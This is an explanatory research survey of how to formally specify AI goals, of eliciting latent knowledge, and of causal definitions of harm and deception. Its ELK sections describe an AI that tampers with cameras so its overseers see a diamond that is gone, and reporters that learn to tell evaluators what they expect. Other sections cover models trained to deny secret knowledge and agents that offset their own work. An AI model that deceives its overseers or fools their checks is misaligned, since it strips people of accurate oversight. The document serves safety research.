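| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The translation is imperfect, since four squares cannot behave exactly like five. In the five-square model, an agent on square 3 that steps right always reaches square 4. In the old model, it starts on square 2 or 3 and ends on 3 or 4. Translating back with de Blanc's second map gives square 4 a probability of only 36% and the right end about 50%. The translated goal still puts all the value on the right end, as most people would expect.

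In the short corridor, though, "the right end" and "three steps from the left end" were the same square, and the original goal did not distinguish them. De Blanc thought stopping one step short of the new right end was barely defensible. His method picks the end because the sensor reports ends, but relying on the sensor can go wrong. Suppose the new model also has a spot where a mirror makes the sensor report "right end" by mistake. In the old model, only the right end gives that reading, so a translation that matched the mirror spot entirely with other squares would get an infinite penalty. Matching the spot completely with the right end predicts the reading best, so standing in front of the mirror would count as success.

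Newman's objection to Russell may explain why the sensor matters so much, since de Blanc's two models share only their structure, sensor readings and actions. De Blanc described his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and hoped others would find better ones. Stuart Armstrong, interviewed in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), works on the related problem of extending a concept such as "mass" to special relativity. Physicists can extend mass as a quantity that grows with speed or as one that doesn't, and Newton's physics gives no reason to choose between them.

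### Defining a goal by a person's record

Paul Christiano tried to write a goal that no change of physics could upset. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, took up an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity, which is to specify a procedure for finding out what is good instead of specifying what is good. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* puts the idea in one line. The value of a world *w* is

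*U*(*w*) = how good I would judge *w* to be after an idealised process of reflection.

The difficulty is to turn "I" and "would judge" into mathematics. The construction goes roughly like this:

1. Make a long record of what a person perceives and does, as a series of inputs *x*₁, *x*₂, … and outputs *y*₁, *y*₂, …
2. Consider every program that produces the recorded outputs when it gets the recorded inputs, and give a program of *L* bits the weight 2^−*L*.
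3. Treat the programs with the most weight as a model of the person. Define what this model would conclude in an imaginary environment with safe surroundings, powerful computers and as much time as it wants.
4. Make that conclusion the AI's goal.

The weights favor simple explanations. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a program that is ten bits longer counts for about a thousandth as much. Many programs fit any record, including one that just stores the recorded outputs and then prints zeros forever. If the outputs take up a billion bits that nobody can compress, that program is more than a billion bits long. A program that computes the outputs from a description of the person's brain needs to store the brain only once, so it should be shorter if the record is long enough.

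This definition consists only of a string on a disk and some mathematics about programs, and neither changes when the AI adopts a new theory of physics. The AI only has to reason about the likely result of the reflection, as people reason about calculations they have not finished. Running the reflection might take longer than any computer could manage. The definition uses simplicity to pick the intended interpretation from all those that fit, as Lewis used naturalness.

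Christiano's construction also avoids a problem with inferring a person's values directly from behaviour. The same choices could come from someone who pursues a goal competently or from someone who wants the opposite and always chooses badly. A preference for simple explanations does not rule out the second, because it is about as simple as the first. In Christiano's version, nobody has to separate the values from the mistakes, because the modelled person reflects, mistakes included, and is supposed to notice those mistakes.

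### Is the simplest program the person?

Christiano himself had published the most serious doubts about step 2 a few months earlier, in *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011). The laws of physics may have a very short description, so the shortest program that fits the record might simulate the whole universe and then point to the place where the person's outputs appear. That program would fit the record perfectly but contain no separate model of the person, so it is unclear what it would mean to put "the person" into an imaginary room with a powerful computer.

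The record also comes from instruments, so a program that models the person together with the recording equipment fits the record at least as well as one that models the person alone. The two programs could give different results in a room where the equipment is missing or broken.

A stranger worry is that someone inside one of the programs might interfere. Mark Xu explains the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. The Solomonoff prior gives shorter programs more weight, and some lawful universes take only a few bits to specify. One example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, where very complex patterns can develop. Some such universes may contain intelligent beings. If these beings work out that somebody elsewhere uses the prior for an important decision, they have a reason to produce the expected outputs for the length of the record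 and then switch to outputs that serve their own ends. If their program were 20 bits shorter than the honest model of the person, it would have about a million times the weight.

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* replies that no program can compute the Solomonoff prior, so beings inside a program cannot, strictly, use it or simulate anyone who does. This weakens the argument, though the beings might manage with a rough estimate. Another reply is that it is correct reasoning to take such beings seriously. If someone is probably simulating us and about to interfere, we should expect interference. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes a move from this view somewhat towards Christiano's. Even if this second reply is right about prediction, it doesn't fix the definition of a goal, because people who want an AI to follow a particular person's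 judgement don't want it to follow a simulator's, however probable the simulator is.

There are also doubts about step 3. A foolish person might reflect for a thousand years and still reach foolish conclusions, and nobody knows how wise the person would need to be. *An argument against indirect normativity* reports an objection involving blackmail that Christiano agreed was serious, but leaves out the details because the forum where it was posted had banned the subject. A commenter replied that blackmail by distant agents would threaten many kinds of AI, whether or not they had indirect goals.

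Christiano claimed that, as far as he knew, the proposal was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he never considered it an adequate solution. Its precision was an advance because critics could now point to the step they rejected. But the definition still depends on the assumption that the simplest program fitting the record is the person. If that assumption is false, the goal is still well defined, but the AI pursues the conclusions of something other than the person.

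### Asking what the answer would have been

The research organisation Orthogonal later tried to do without a separate model of the person. In its proposal, question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI), a person receives a file containing a question and later produces a file containing an answer. The AI's goal depends on what the answer would have been if the question had been different. The person could spend the interval between question and answer thinking, or use the answer to request another interval.

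The AI has to locate the two files in its model of the world. *A rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* uses a function called a carver, which splits a world into a piece of data and everything else, and can replace that data with other data. Most carvings produce meaningless results in most worlds. The hope is that working carvings will give the same result often enough to outweigh the meaningless ones. Leake and Persson give the full mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*.

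*Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change* argues that a file is easier to point to than a diamond, because a definition of "diamond" has to survive changes in physics. That seems right, since one can at least check whether a candidate has the correct bits. However, a backup disk may hold a copy of the question file with the same bits, and changing that copy would not change what the person reads. So the AI also has to identify which copy the person opened, and that depends on causes in the world.

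### Values about things nobody observes

John Wentworth, later a co-author of *Natural Latents*, described the general difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). Suppose an AI tries to learn what someone wants by asking them to rank snapshots of possible worlds. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in a distant country. The person would much prefer the world without it, but they will probably rank the two about equally, because nothing in the snapshots draws attention to the difference.

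The person's values concern the genocide, not the pictures. In statistical terms, they depend on latent (hidden) variables in the person's model of the world. The AI has a different and possibly much better model, so to act on those values it needs a pointer from each variable to something in its own model.

This resembles de Blanc's problem, except that the old model is now in somebody's head and nobody can write down its states. A pointer may also refer to nothing. For example, someone may want to please the spirits of their ancestors, but an accurate model of the world may contain no spirits. A person may also care about a variable they have never estimated, as most people care about the safety of bridges they have never thought about. *Natural Latents* gives conditions under which two modellers can translate a variable without loss, but people may also care about variables that don't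 meet those conditions.

### The diamond in the vault

Even if the AI's model contains the right variable, its owners still have to extract that variable's value. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate this with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A prediction model forecasts what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions, and a planner picks a sequence whose forecast looks good. But a sequence of actions could leave the cameras showing a diamond that is no longer there, for instance by putting a picture of it in front of the lens.

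The prediction model may well represent the fact that this has happened. As Christiano explains in the summary of a talk, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which Gerlach announced, a model that predicts video has to keep track of whatever helps it predict, such as where objects are and how fast they are moving. After a theft, representing that the camera is now filming a photograph helps the model predict the next frame. This information is somewhere among the model's internal numbers, in a form that people cannot read.

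The owners could train a second program, the reporter, to read those numbers and answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" They reward it for matching the answers of people who watch the video. Two quite different reporters would do well:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Answer based on the model's knowledge | Answer a human viewer would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
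| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves a picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

Christiano and colleagues call a reporter that always answers from the model's knowledge a direct translator, and one that always predicts the viewer's answer a human simulator. If the training examples include only the top two rows, both reporters get every answer right, so no score computed from those answers can distinguish them. The same argument applied to the two tablet houses.

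Adding the bottom row makes matters worse if people label it from the video, because training then favours the human simulator. If the viewers are fooled in 10 of 1,000 training examples, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator matches only 990. The owners can correct some of those labels by searching the vault, but they can't correct labels affected by tricks they have not noticed.

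The direct translator only has to read out a fact already in the model, so it might be simpler, and training might settle on it for that reason. But the model may represent the vault very differently from how humans do, so that translating "the diamond" takes a long program. A good simulation of a human viewer might then be shorter. Here again, the result depends on whether the simplest program that fits the data is the intended one.

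### A proof that good feedback is not enough

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this argument into a theorem. They first distinguish truth from honesty. An answer *y* to a question about a variable *Y* is truthful if *Y* = *y*. It is honest if, for every other possible value *z*,

Pr[*Y* = *y*, given what the agent observes] ≥ Pr[*Y* = *z*, given what the agent observes],

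where the probabilities come from the agent's own model. If an agent gives a 70% chance that the diamond is in the vault, "yes" is the honest answer even if a thief has taken it. Friedl and colleagues prove that in suitable environments the two coincide for an agent that is capable enough and has enough information. Rewarding true answers therefore looks like a sensible way to train honesty.

Their main results concern what such training can guarantee. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the agent can learn their pattern, then every optimal agent gives the evaluator's answers instead of honest ones. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, an agent that answers honestly and one that gives the evaluator's answers both perform optimally in training. A training method that doesn't distinguish between optimal agents may then produce either.

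Another example is closer to present-day work than the vault. An engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and all the labels are right. An AI trained on these labels could learn either to detect faults or to predict which label the engineer would give. The two would differ only on code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice, where nobody has a label to check the AI's answer against.

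The theorem rules out only certainty of success. Training might still produce honest agents nearly every time, and the theorem does not cover methods that inspect the agent's internal workings. Friedl and colleagues also simplify the problem by assuming that the developers and the agent use the same variables. They ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in one's model of the world, which is the difficulty that de Blanc and Wentworth described.

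### What researchers have extracted so far

Looking inside language models has worked better than the theorem might suggest. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2024) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained probes, which use a weighted sum of a model's internal numbers to estimate whether a statement is true. Probes on the middle layers usually gave the correct answer even when the model's output was wrong. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, measured by how well its scores separated true statements from false ones.

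In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model replied as if the user were female but, when asked, denied knowing the user's gender. A language model acting as auditor then tried to guess the secret using various techniques. The most effective ones relied on prefilling, which does not require access to the model's internals. The auditor's side writes the opening words of an answer and the model continues it, often revealing the secret.

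*MechELK* (2026) locates the internal parts of a model that seem to carry a piece of knowledge, changes them to check that they affect the answer, and then steers the model into expressing that knowledge. It identified hidden knowledge in 78.3% of the cases where the model's ordinary output was wrong or evasive. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona inside the model to report on the model's knowledge, so that the persona has direct access to the same internal states.

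These results are encouraging and show that a model's output is often a poor guide to what it has learned. But researchers can calculate a figure like 78.3% only if they have the right answers, and nobody has them in the cases that worry Christiano and colleagues. A probe also learns from human labels, so one that scores well on checkable statements might be tracking what people believe rather than what is true. Mallen and colleagues could tell the difference because they had planted the errors themselves.

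*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes training a model to answer under several levels of oversight, each identified in its input, then asking it in deployment for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. For the vault, the levels might be a viewer with one camera, a viewer with three, and a guard who searches the room. The model might infer from the differences between them that better evaluators are harder to fool, and answer as an evaluator who is never fooled would. But it might instead learn to imitate the guard, who can also miss things, because the labels from the three levels are consistent with both behaviors.

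Even with a direct translator, the owners would still depend on the AI's model of the vault. If a thief swapped the diamond for a glass copy and the model represented the copy as the original, the translator would honestly answer that the diamond was there.

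## Formal definitions of harm (from 2022)

Even if an AI's owners could read everything in its model of the world, they would still have to decide which events in it count as harm. Philosophers usually use the counterfactual comparative account, on which an act harms someone if they would have been better off without it. This works for most ordinary cases, but it gives counterintuitive results in two kinds of case. If a thief robs a man just before a second thief would have done so, the man is no worse off than he would have been, so the account implies that the first thief did him no harm. It also implies that someone who thinks of giving a friend a present, then decides against it, has harmed the friend.

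The philosopher Ben Bradley considered both problems very serious. In 2012, he called the notion of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it with better-behaved notions. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) quotes this passage. In 2022, two groups of researchers tried to save the notion of harm using the mathematics of cause and effect.

### Calculating what would have happened

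A structural causal model is a set of variables linked by equations. Each equation computes one variable from its causes, and anything the model does not explain goes into background variables with known probabilities. To work out what would have happened under a different action, one updates the background variables' probabilities using what did happen, then changes the action and solves the equations again.

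Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use the example of a disease that kills half of the people who get no treatment. In their model, half of all patients are robust enough to survive unaided, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. These three traits are independent of one another. The equations are:

- With no treatment, a patient survives if she is robust.
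- With treatment 1, she survives if she is robust or not resistant.
- With treatment 2, she survives if she is not allergic.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 80% | 80% |
| Survive, but would have died untreated | 30% | 40% |
| Die, but would have survived untreated | 0% | 10% |

A patient who dies after taking treatment 2 must have been allergic to it. Her death gives no evidence about whether she was robust, so there is a 50% chance she would have lived without the treatment. A patient who dies after treatment 1 cannot have been robust, so she would have died anyway.

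The general definition compares what happened with a default action, written *a*₀. Let *a* be the action taken, *x* the circumstances, *y* the outcome, and *U* a function that measures how good the result is for the person. Let *Y*₀ be the outcome that the default would have led to. The harm is

*h*(*a*, *x*, *y*) = Σ Pr[*Y*₀ = *y*′, given *a*, *x*, *y*] × max(0, *U*(*a*₀, *x*, *y*′) − *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*)),

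where the sum runs over all outcomes *y*′. The maximum ensures that only cases in which the person would have been better off count as harm. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit. To estimate harm before acting, one averages *h* over the possible outcomes. If survival is worth 1, death is worth 0 and the default is no treatment, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2.

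No amount of data on who lived and who died could distinguish the two treatments. In the invariance argument only the bits were identical, but here the statistics of real outcomes are identical too. The treatments differ in what would otherwise have happened to the same patients, which nobody can observe.

Even for treatment 2 alone, a trial can't determine how many patients the treatment harms. If the allergy struck only patients who were going to die anyway, the treatment would harm nobody. If it struck only robust patients, the treatment would kill 20% of all patients, who would have lived without it. In both cases, 50% survive without the treatment and 80% with it. To narrow down the amount of harm, researchers would have to learn something about the mechanism, for instance by finding a way to test patients for the allergy and robustness beforehand.

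The definition gives the two tablet houses different verdicts, which no security game could do. If the default is a visit to a competent pharmacist, "take ten tablets" causes harm in the house with 10 mg tablets but not in the other. But the definition takes the causal model as an input, so someone must already have included the tablet strength in that model.

### Objectives based only on outcomes

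Expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the difference in expected utility between an action and the default. For both treatments that difference is 0.3, since 0.3 − 0 = 0.4 − 0.1. An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between them, and it would accept any extra harm for an equal extra benefit. Richens and colleagues propose maximising *U* − λ*h* instead, where λ sets how strongly the agent avoids harm. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

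Harm aversion differs from ordinary risk aversion. In another example, Alice invests $80 with an average return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply her investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 whatever happens, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that maximises the average return multiplies the investment by 20, so if Alice would have lost $100, she loses $2,000. A risk-averse assistant, which subtracts a multiple of the variance, never makes the $10 trade, however strong its aversion to risk. It resizes or cancels the investment instead, because its objective treats the market's fluctuations as if the assistant had caused them. An assistant with a strong enough aversion to harm makes the $10 trade, because the trade cannot leave Alice worse off than she would otherwise have been.

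Richens and colleagues prove that a designer cannot, in general, get the same behaviour by simpler means, such as adding a penalty for deaths after treatment 2. Their theorem covers any objective that averages a score *J*(*a*, *x*, *y*), which depends only on the action, the circumstances and the actual outcome. Standard machine learning objectives are of this kind, including those that use human feedback. The theorem assumes that outcomes matter enough to the user that, for the default and two other actions, the best result of each is better than the worst result of either of the others.

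Under these conditions, there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes that can make maximising *J* needlessly harmful, meaning that another action would have been at least as good for the user on average and less harmful. Retraining the agent after the change does not help if *J* stays the same.

For example, suppose the extra penalty makes *J* favour treatment 1. If the treatments exchanged mechanisms, treatment 1 would cause the allergic deaths and treatment 2 would never kill anyone. The survival rates would not change, so *J* would still favour treatment 1, even though it would now be the harmful one. If *J* favoured treatment 2 instead, it would favour the harmful treatment in the original world.

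The theorem shows only that such a change exists, not that it is likely. As stated, it also seems to omit an exception. An objective that always selects the default action never does harm by this definition, because harm is measured against the default, though an assistant built that way would be of little use.

In practice, reducing harm may require giving up little benefit. Richens and colleagues used a model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, based on data from randomised trials. They defined harm as worse symptoms than the patient would have had without the drug, which leaves out side effects. The dose with the largest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. A lower dose could reduce the expected harm by 90% while reducing the average effect by only 2%. The 90% figure depends on how the model links one patient's responses to different doses. The trials cannot confirm that link, because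 nobody can observe how the same patient would have responded to another dose at the same time.

### A definition based on causing a bad outcome

Beckers and colleagues also use causal models, but in place of a default action they have a default utility *d*, a level of well-being against which to measure the outcome. An action harms someone if it meets the first two of these conditions, and strictly harms them if it meets all three for the same alternative:

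- H1: The outcome is worse for the person than *d*.
- H2: There is an alternative action such that taking the actual one instead caused this outcome instead of a better one.
- H3: The outcome that would really have followed from the alternative is no worse than the actual one.

"Caused" has a technical meaning here, taken from Halpern's earlier work. To test whether an action caused an outcome, one changes the action and may hold some other variables at their actual values.

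This handles the thief who gets there first, as well as a stranger case of Bradley's. Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so on the comparative account the heart attack did not harm him. In the model, Batman dies if his heart stops or if the cannonball kills him, and the cannonball can kill him only if his heart is still beating. If we remove the heart attack but hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him, Batman lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death, and if the default is being alive, it harmed him.

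Under H2, a surgeon whose best possible operation brings only temporary relief also does not count as harming the patient. The patient remains below the default of good health, but the surgeon did not cause that outcome instead of a better one.

### Golf clubs and tips

Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. In another case, he considers tipping a waiter but decides to keep the money. The two cases have the same causal structure: one variable represents whether Batman gives, another represents whether the other person receives, and the second always equals the first. The utilities can also be the same, with 1 for receiving and 0 for not receiving.

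| Case | Actual utility | Default utility | Harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin has no reason to expect clubs | 0 | 0 | No |
| Robin is Batman's caddy and gets new clubs every season | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| The waiter works in the United States | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| The waiter works where nobody expects a tip | 0 | 0 | No |

H2 holds in every row because giving would have led to a better outcome. Only H1 changes, because the default changes. An AI with a perfect model of how money gets from diners to waiters could not use it to determine whether H1 holds. Even if the model included the waiters' expectations, someone would still have to decide that those expectations set the default.

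Beckers and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage and give no general rule for choosing *d*. People who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending the patient's life can express this as a disagreement about the default. Richens and colleagues treat the golf clubs similarly. By default, a friend does not hand over clubs, but a shop assistant whose customer has paid for them does. Anyone who builds a safety specification on either definition first has to decide what the default is.

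### A car that steers into the fence

The list of available actions also matters. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead on a highway. The self-driving car's driver, Bob, would need up to 10 seconds to take over, but the cars will collide in 8. The system steers into the safety fence and Bob is injured, but less badly than he would have been in a collision. Let his utility be 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 after hitting the fence and 0 after a collision, and let the default be 1.

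H1 holds, since 0.5 is less than 1. H2 also holds, because if we hold fixed the fact that Bob's car never hit the other one, he would have been unhurt had the system not steered into the fence. The system therefore harmed him. But H3 fails, because the cars would have collided if the system had really done nothing, so the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified.

Bob disagrees. He says that if the system had alerted him, he would have swerved around the stationary car and returned to his lane. If the model includes an alert as a third action, and Bob is right about his driving, H3 holds and the system strictly harmed him. The definition shows that they disagree about whether an alert was an option, and perhaps about how well Bob drives, but it doesn't settle who is right.

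### What each side says against the other

Beckers and colleagues object that measuring harm against a default action can miss accidental harm. Suppose a doctor prescribes the drug that the guidelines recommend, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor took the default action and the formula gives a harm of zero. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison and doesn't have to be the right thing to do. Someone who wants to know whether the drug hurt the patient should compare it with no drug, which gives a harm above zero. This answers the example, but the person asking has to know which comparison they want before using the formula.

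The other main objection concerns the two thieves. Under the basic formula, there is no harm in that example, so Richens and colleagues have a second version that counts only some of the paths by which an action affects the victim. Leaving out the path through the second thief's decision gives the expected answer. Beckers and colleagues object that there is no rule for choosing which paths to leave out, so the modeller can tailor the result.

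Richens and colleagues compare two stories that have the same causal model apart from the labels. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob and thereby prevents Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to stop her, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. Intuitively, Alice harms Bob in the first story but not in the second. They conclude that "harm" can mean either the direct harm of an act or its total harm, and that anyone asking whether an act is harmful has to specify which.

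They argue in turn that the rival definition finds harm where there is none. A soldier is drowning in a river, and his officer decides not to swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter will fire if the officer attempts a rescue and another will fire if he doesn't, so the soldier dies either way. Under the rival definition, the officer harmed the soldier, because a rescue would have saved him if we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire. This verdict is doubtful, but the same step gave the right answer about the cannonball.

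Choosing a default utility can also be awkward. Suppose a thief takes money from Bob and a colleague replaces it, so Bob ends up where he started. H1 then fails, and under the definition the theft did no harm, unless Bob's default utility is higher than the utility he started with.

Two further objections concern measurement. Beckers and colleagues quantify harm in a companion paper by comparing an action with the best alternative. Treatment 1 then counts as harmful because 16% of all patients in the model above die after it but would have survived with treatment 2, although treatment 1 never leaves anyone worse off than no treatment. The definition also requires checking every alternative action and every set of facts that one might hold fixed, which is impractical in large models. Beckers and colleagues expect real cases to need only a few variables with a few values each, but even the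 aripiprazole model has a continuous range of doses.

Both definitions give the expected answer in most of these stories once someone has picked a suitable default, path or list of actions. People could pick suitable ones because they already knew which answer they wanted, but an AI in a new situation wouldn't know the answer in advance.

### Side effects compared with what?

Researchers had already met the default problem when they tried to stop AI agents from causing damage that nobody had thought to forbid. One approach penalises an agent for changing its surroundings, which requires a baseline, a state of the world to compare the actual one with. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) describes three baselines:

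- The starting state is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action.

Suppose an agent gets a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off the end and breaks. Some time after the rescue, what the agent should do with the vase depends on the baseline.

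| Baseline | The vase in the baseline | What the penalty encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Whole, on the belt | Keeping the vase whole |
| Inaction | Broken | Putting the vase back so that it breaks |
| Stepwise inaction | Whole, off the belt | Leaving the vase where it is |

An agent with the inaction baseline collects its reward and then undoes its good work, which researchers call offsetting. *Low impact agency* (2023) points out that such an agent has a reason to reverse anything it has done, even if that causes harm. The starting-state baseline works well for the vase, but *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) notes that it counts all natural change as a side effect. If the belt carried someone's lunch, an agent with this baseline would have a reason to stop them from eating it.

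Stepwise inaction avoids both problems, and recent work still uses it. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) chose it because it does not penalise the same action repeatedly and gives no penalty for doing nothing. But *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out that doing nothing is not always safe and that offsetting is sometimes desirable. For example, letting go of the wheel is the wrong baseline for a self-driving car steering on a motorway. Similarly, a robot that opens the front door to collect a parcel should shut it again, even though the stepwise baseline includes the open door from then on.

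### Estimating harm from data

After people agree on a default, they still have to estimate how much harm an action does. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies systems that give an expert a short list of possible answers, such as diagnoses, and require her to choose from it. These systems can make experts more accurate on average, but they cause harm when the list leaves out the right answer and the expert would have found it alone.

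Straitouri and colleagues assume that if the right answer is on the list, removing wrong ones never turns a correct choice into a mistake. Harm then occurs exactly when the expert's unaided answer was right and the system's list would have omitted it, so it is easy to count from unaided answers. No experiment can verify the assumption, because it concerns what the same expert would do with two different lists in the same case. A weaker assumption, that experts are right at least as often with the shorter list, is testable but gives only a range for the harm. Using real human predictions, Straitouri and colleagues found a trade-off between accuracy and harm, so a designer may have to give up some accuracy to keep harm below a chosen limit.

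Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, argue against all counterfactual definitions of harm. In their hypothetical, patients with latent tuberculosis can receive no treatment, weak antibiotics or strong antibiotics. Outcomes range from 1 (death within a year) to 6 (a complete cure without side effects).

| Option | Possible outcomes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for one sixth of patients, 4 for the rest | 3.5 |
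| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half of patients, 5 for the rest | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths of patients, 6 for the rest | 3.5 |

Strong antibiotics leave at least half of patients better off than no treatment would, and weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones would. But weak antibiotics leave at least two thirds of patients worse off than no treatment would. A doctor who switched whenever a new drug helped at least as many people as it harmed could therefore end up with a drug that harms most patients compared with no treatment.

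This is a serious problem for anyone who only counts the people harmed. It is less serious for Richens and colleagues' formula, which also measures how much worse off they are. Under that formula, benefit minus harm is the difference between two averages, and ranking options by their averages cannot produce a cycle.

Sawant and Stensrud prefer to call a treatment harmful if it lowers average utility compared with standard care. An ordinary trial can measure that, but it can usually only give bounds on counterfactual harm. By their definition, treatments 1 and 2 are equally good again, although one of them kills people who would have lived. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the counterfactual definition to sequences of decisions.

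### What an agent's behaviour reveals

People might also want to know how much harm an AI expects to cause. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, asked how much of this an observer can infer from the AI's behaviour. They assumed favourable conditions, in which the AI acts as though it had a causal model, chooses the best action according to that model, and is right about the effects of its actions in the setting where people observe it.

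Even then, behaviour only narrows down the harm the AI expects. It is even weaker evidence about fairness, because any behaviour is consistent with the AI either expecting or not expecting the same person to fare differently as a member of another group. Bellot and colleagues also show that two internal models can fit all the observed behaviour and still lead the AI to recommend opposite treatments once patients start taking a second drug that changes their blood pressure.

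The treatment example shows that an AI's recommendations and survival predictions may not reveal how much harm it expects to cause. An AI doctor that recommends treatment 2 might believe that the allergy affects only patients who would have died anyway, or only patients who would have lived. Either way, it would recommend the same treatment and correctly predict that 80% of its patients will survive. But it expects to harm nobody under the first belief and to kill one patient in five under the second.

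## Formal definitions of deceiving a person (from 2023)

Suppose a patient asks this AI doctor whether treatment 2 is dangerous, and it truthfully answers that 80% of patients survive. But if the AI expects the treatment to kill people who would have lived without it, the patient may get a false idea of the risk. Has the AI deceived the patient?

Philosophers commonly define deceiving someone as intentionally causing them to have a false belief that the deceiver does not share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) treats lying and deceiving as separate questions, and the AI doctor shows why. Lying requires a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so the doctor did not lie. For a similar reason, according to the encyclopedia, nobody can lie by omission. But the philosopher Joseph Ellin, as discussed in *Joseph Ellin's Definition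 of Lying*, thought people can deceive with true but misleading statements, or by deliberately withholding information so that someone draws a false conclusion.

Philosophers also disagree about whether deception must be intentional. Ellin, for example, thought it could be inadvertent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers a dispute over whether deception has to aim at a false belief or can consist of keeping someone from a true one. A formal definition has to settle these points and specify what it means for a machine to believe or intend something.

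### A weak army that defends

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use definitions that Ward had developed with three other researchers. The setting is a structural causal game, which adds players, decisions and payoffs to a structural causal model. All the definitions refer only to behaviour:

- An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the statement to be false.
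- An agent intends to cause an outcome if, roughly, it would have been willing to switch to some alternative policy had that outcome been guaranteed anyway.
- A signaller deceives a target about a statement if the signaller intentionally causes the target's decision, the target believes the statement, the statement is false, and the signaller does not believe it.

Their main example is a war game. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller observes which. It defends or retreats, and the target observes this before deciding whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 points if the target does not attack, and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The target gets 1 point for attacking a weak signaller or not attacking a strong one.

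In the equilibrium that Sahbane and colleagues study, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if the signaller retreats. A weak signaller gets 2 points by defending but would get 1 by retreating, because the target would then attack.

When a weak signaller defends, all the conditions for deception hold. The target does not attack, just as if it had observed a strong signaller, and it would have attacked had it observed a weak one. It therefore falsely believes that the signaller is strong. If the target would not attack either way, a weak signaller would retreat and get 3 points, so it defends to prevent the attack. The signaller does not believe it is strong, because it would defend whatever type it observed.

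The behavioural test of belief has some odd results. By this test, the signaller does not believe that it is weak either, although it has just observed that it is. The target may know that every signaller defends and that one in ten is weak. It is then right to be 90% confident that a signaller is not weak, and leaving the signaller alone is its best choice. Many people would not say that such a target had been fooled, but the definition counts it as fooled one time in ten because the test depends on what the target does, not on how sure it is.

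Sahbane and colleagues turned the definition into a program that checks every possible starting situation for whether the signaller deceives the target. Its inputs include the whole game, the target's policy and an alternative policy for the signaller. Suppose the target would never attack anyone. A weak signaller that defends sends the same signal as before, but the target would have left it alone even after observing its weakness. Under the definition, the target therefore has no belief about the signaller's strength, and the program reports no deception.

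The target's policy is thus a belief model, a description of what someone believes and how a message changes it. Anyone applying the definition has to trust this model, and also the payoffs, because the test of intention depends on them. A designer can write both down for a two-player game, but someone would have to find them out for a patient or a voter.

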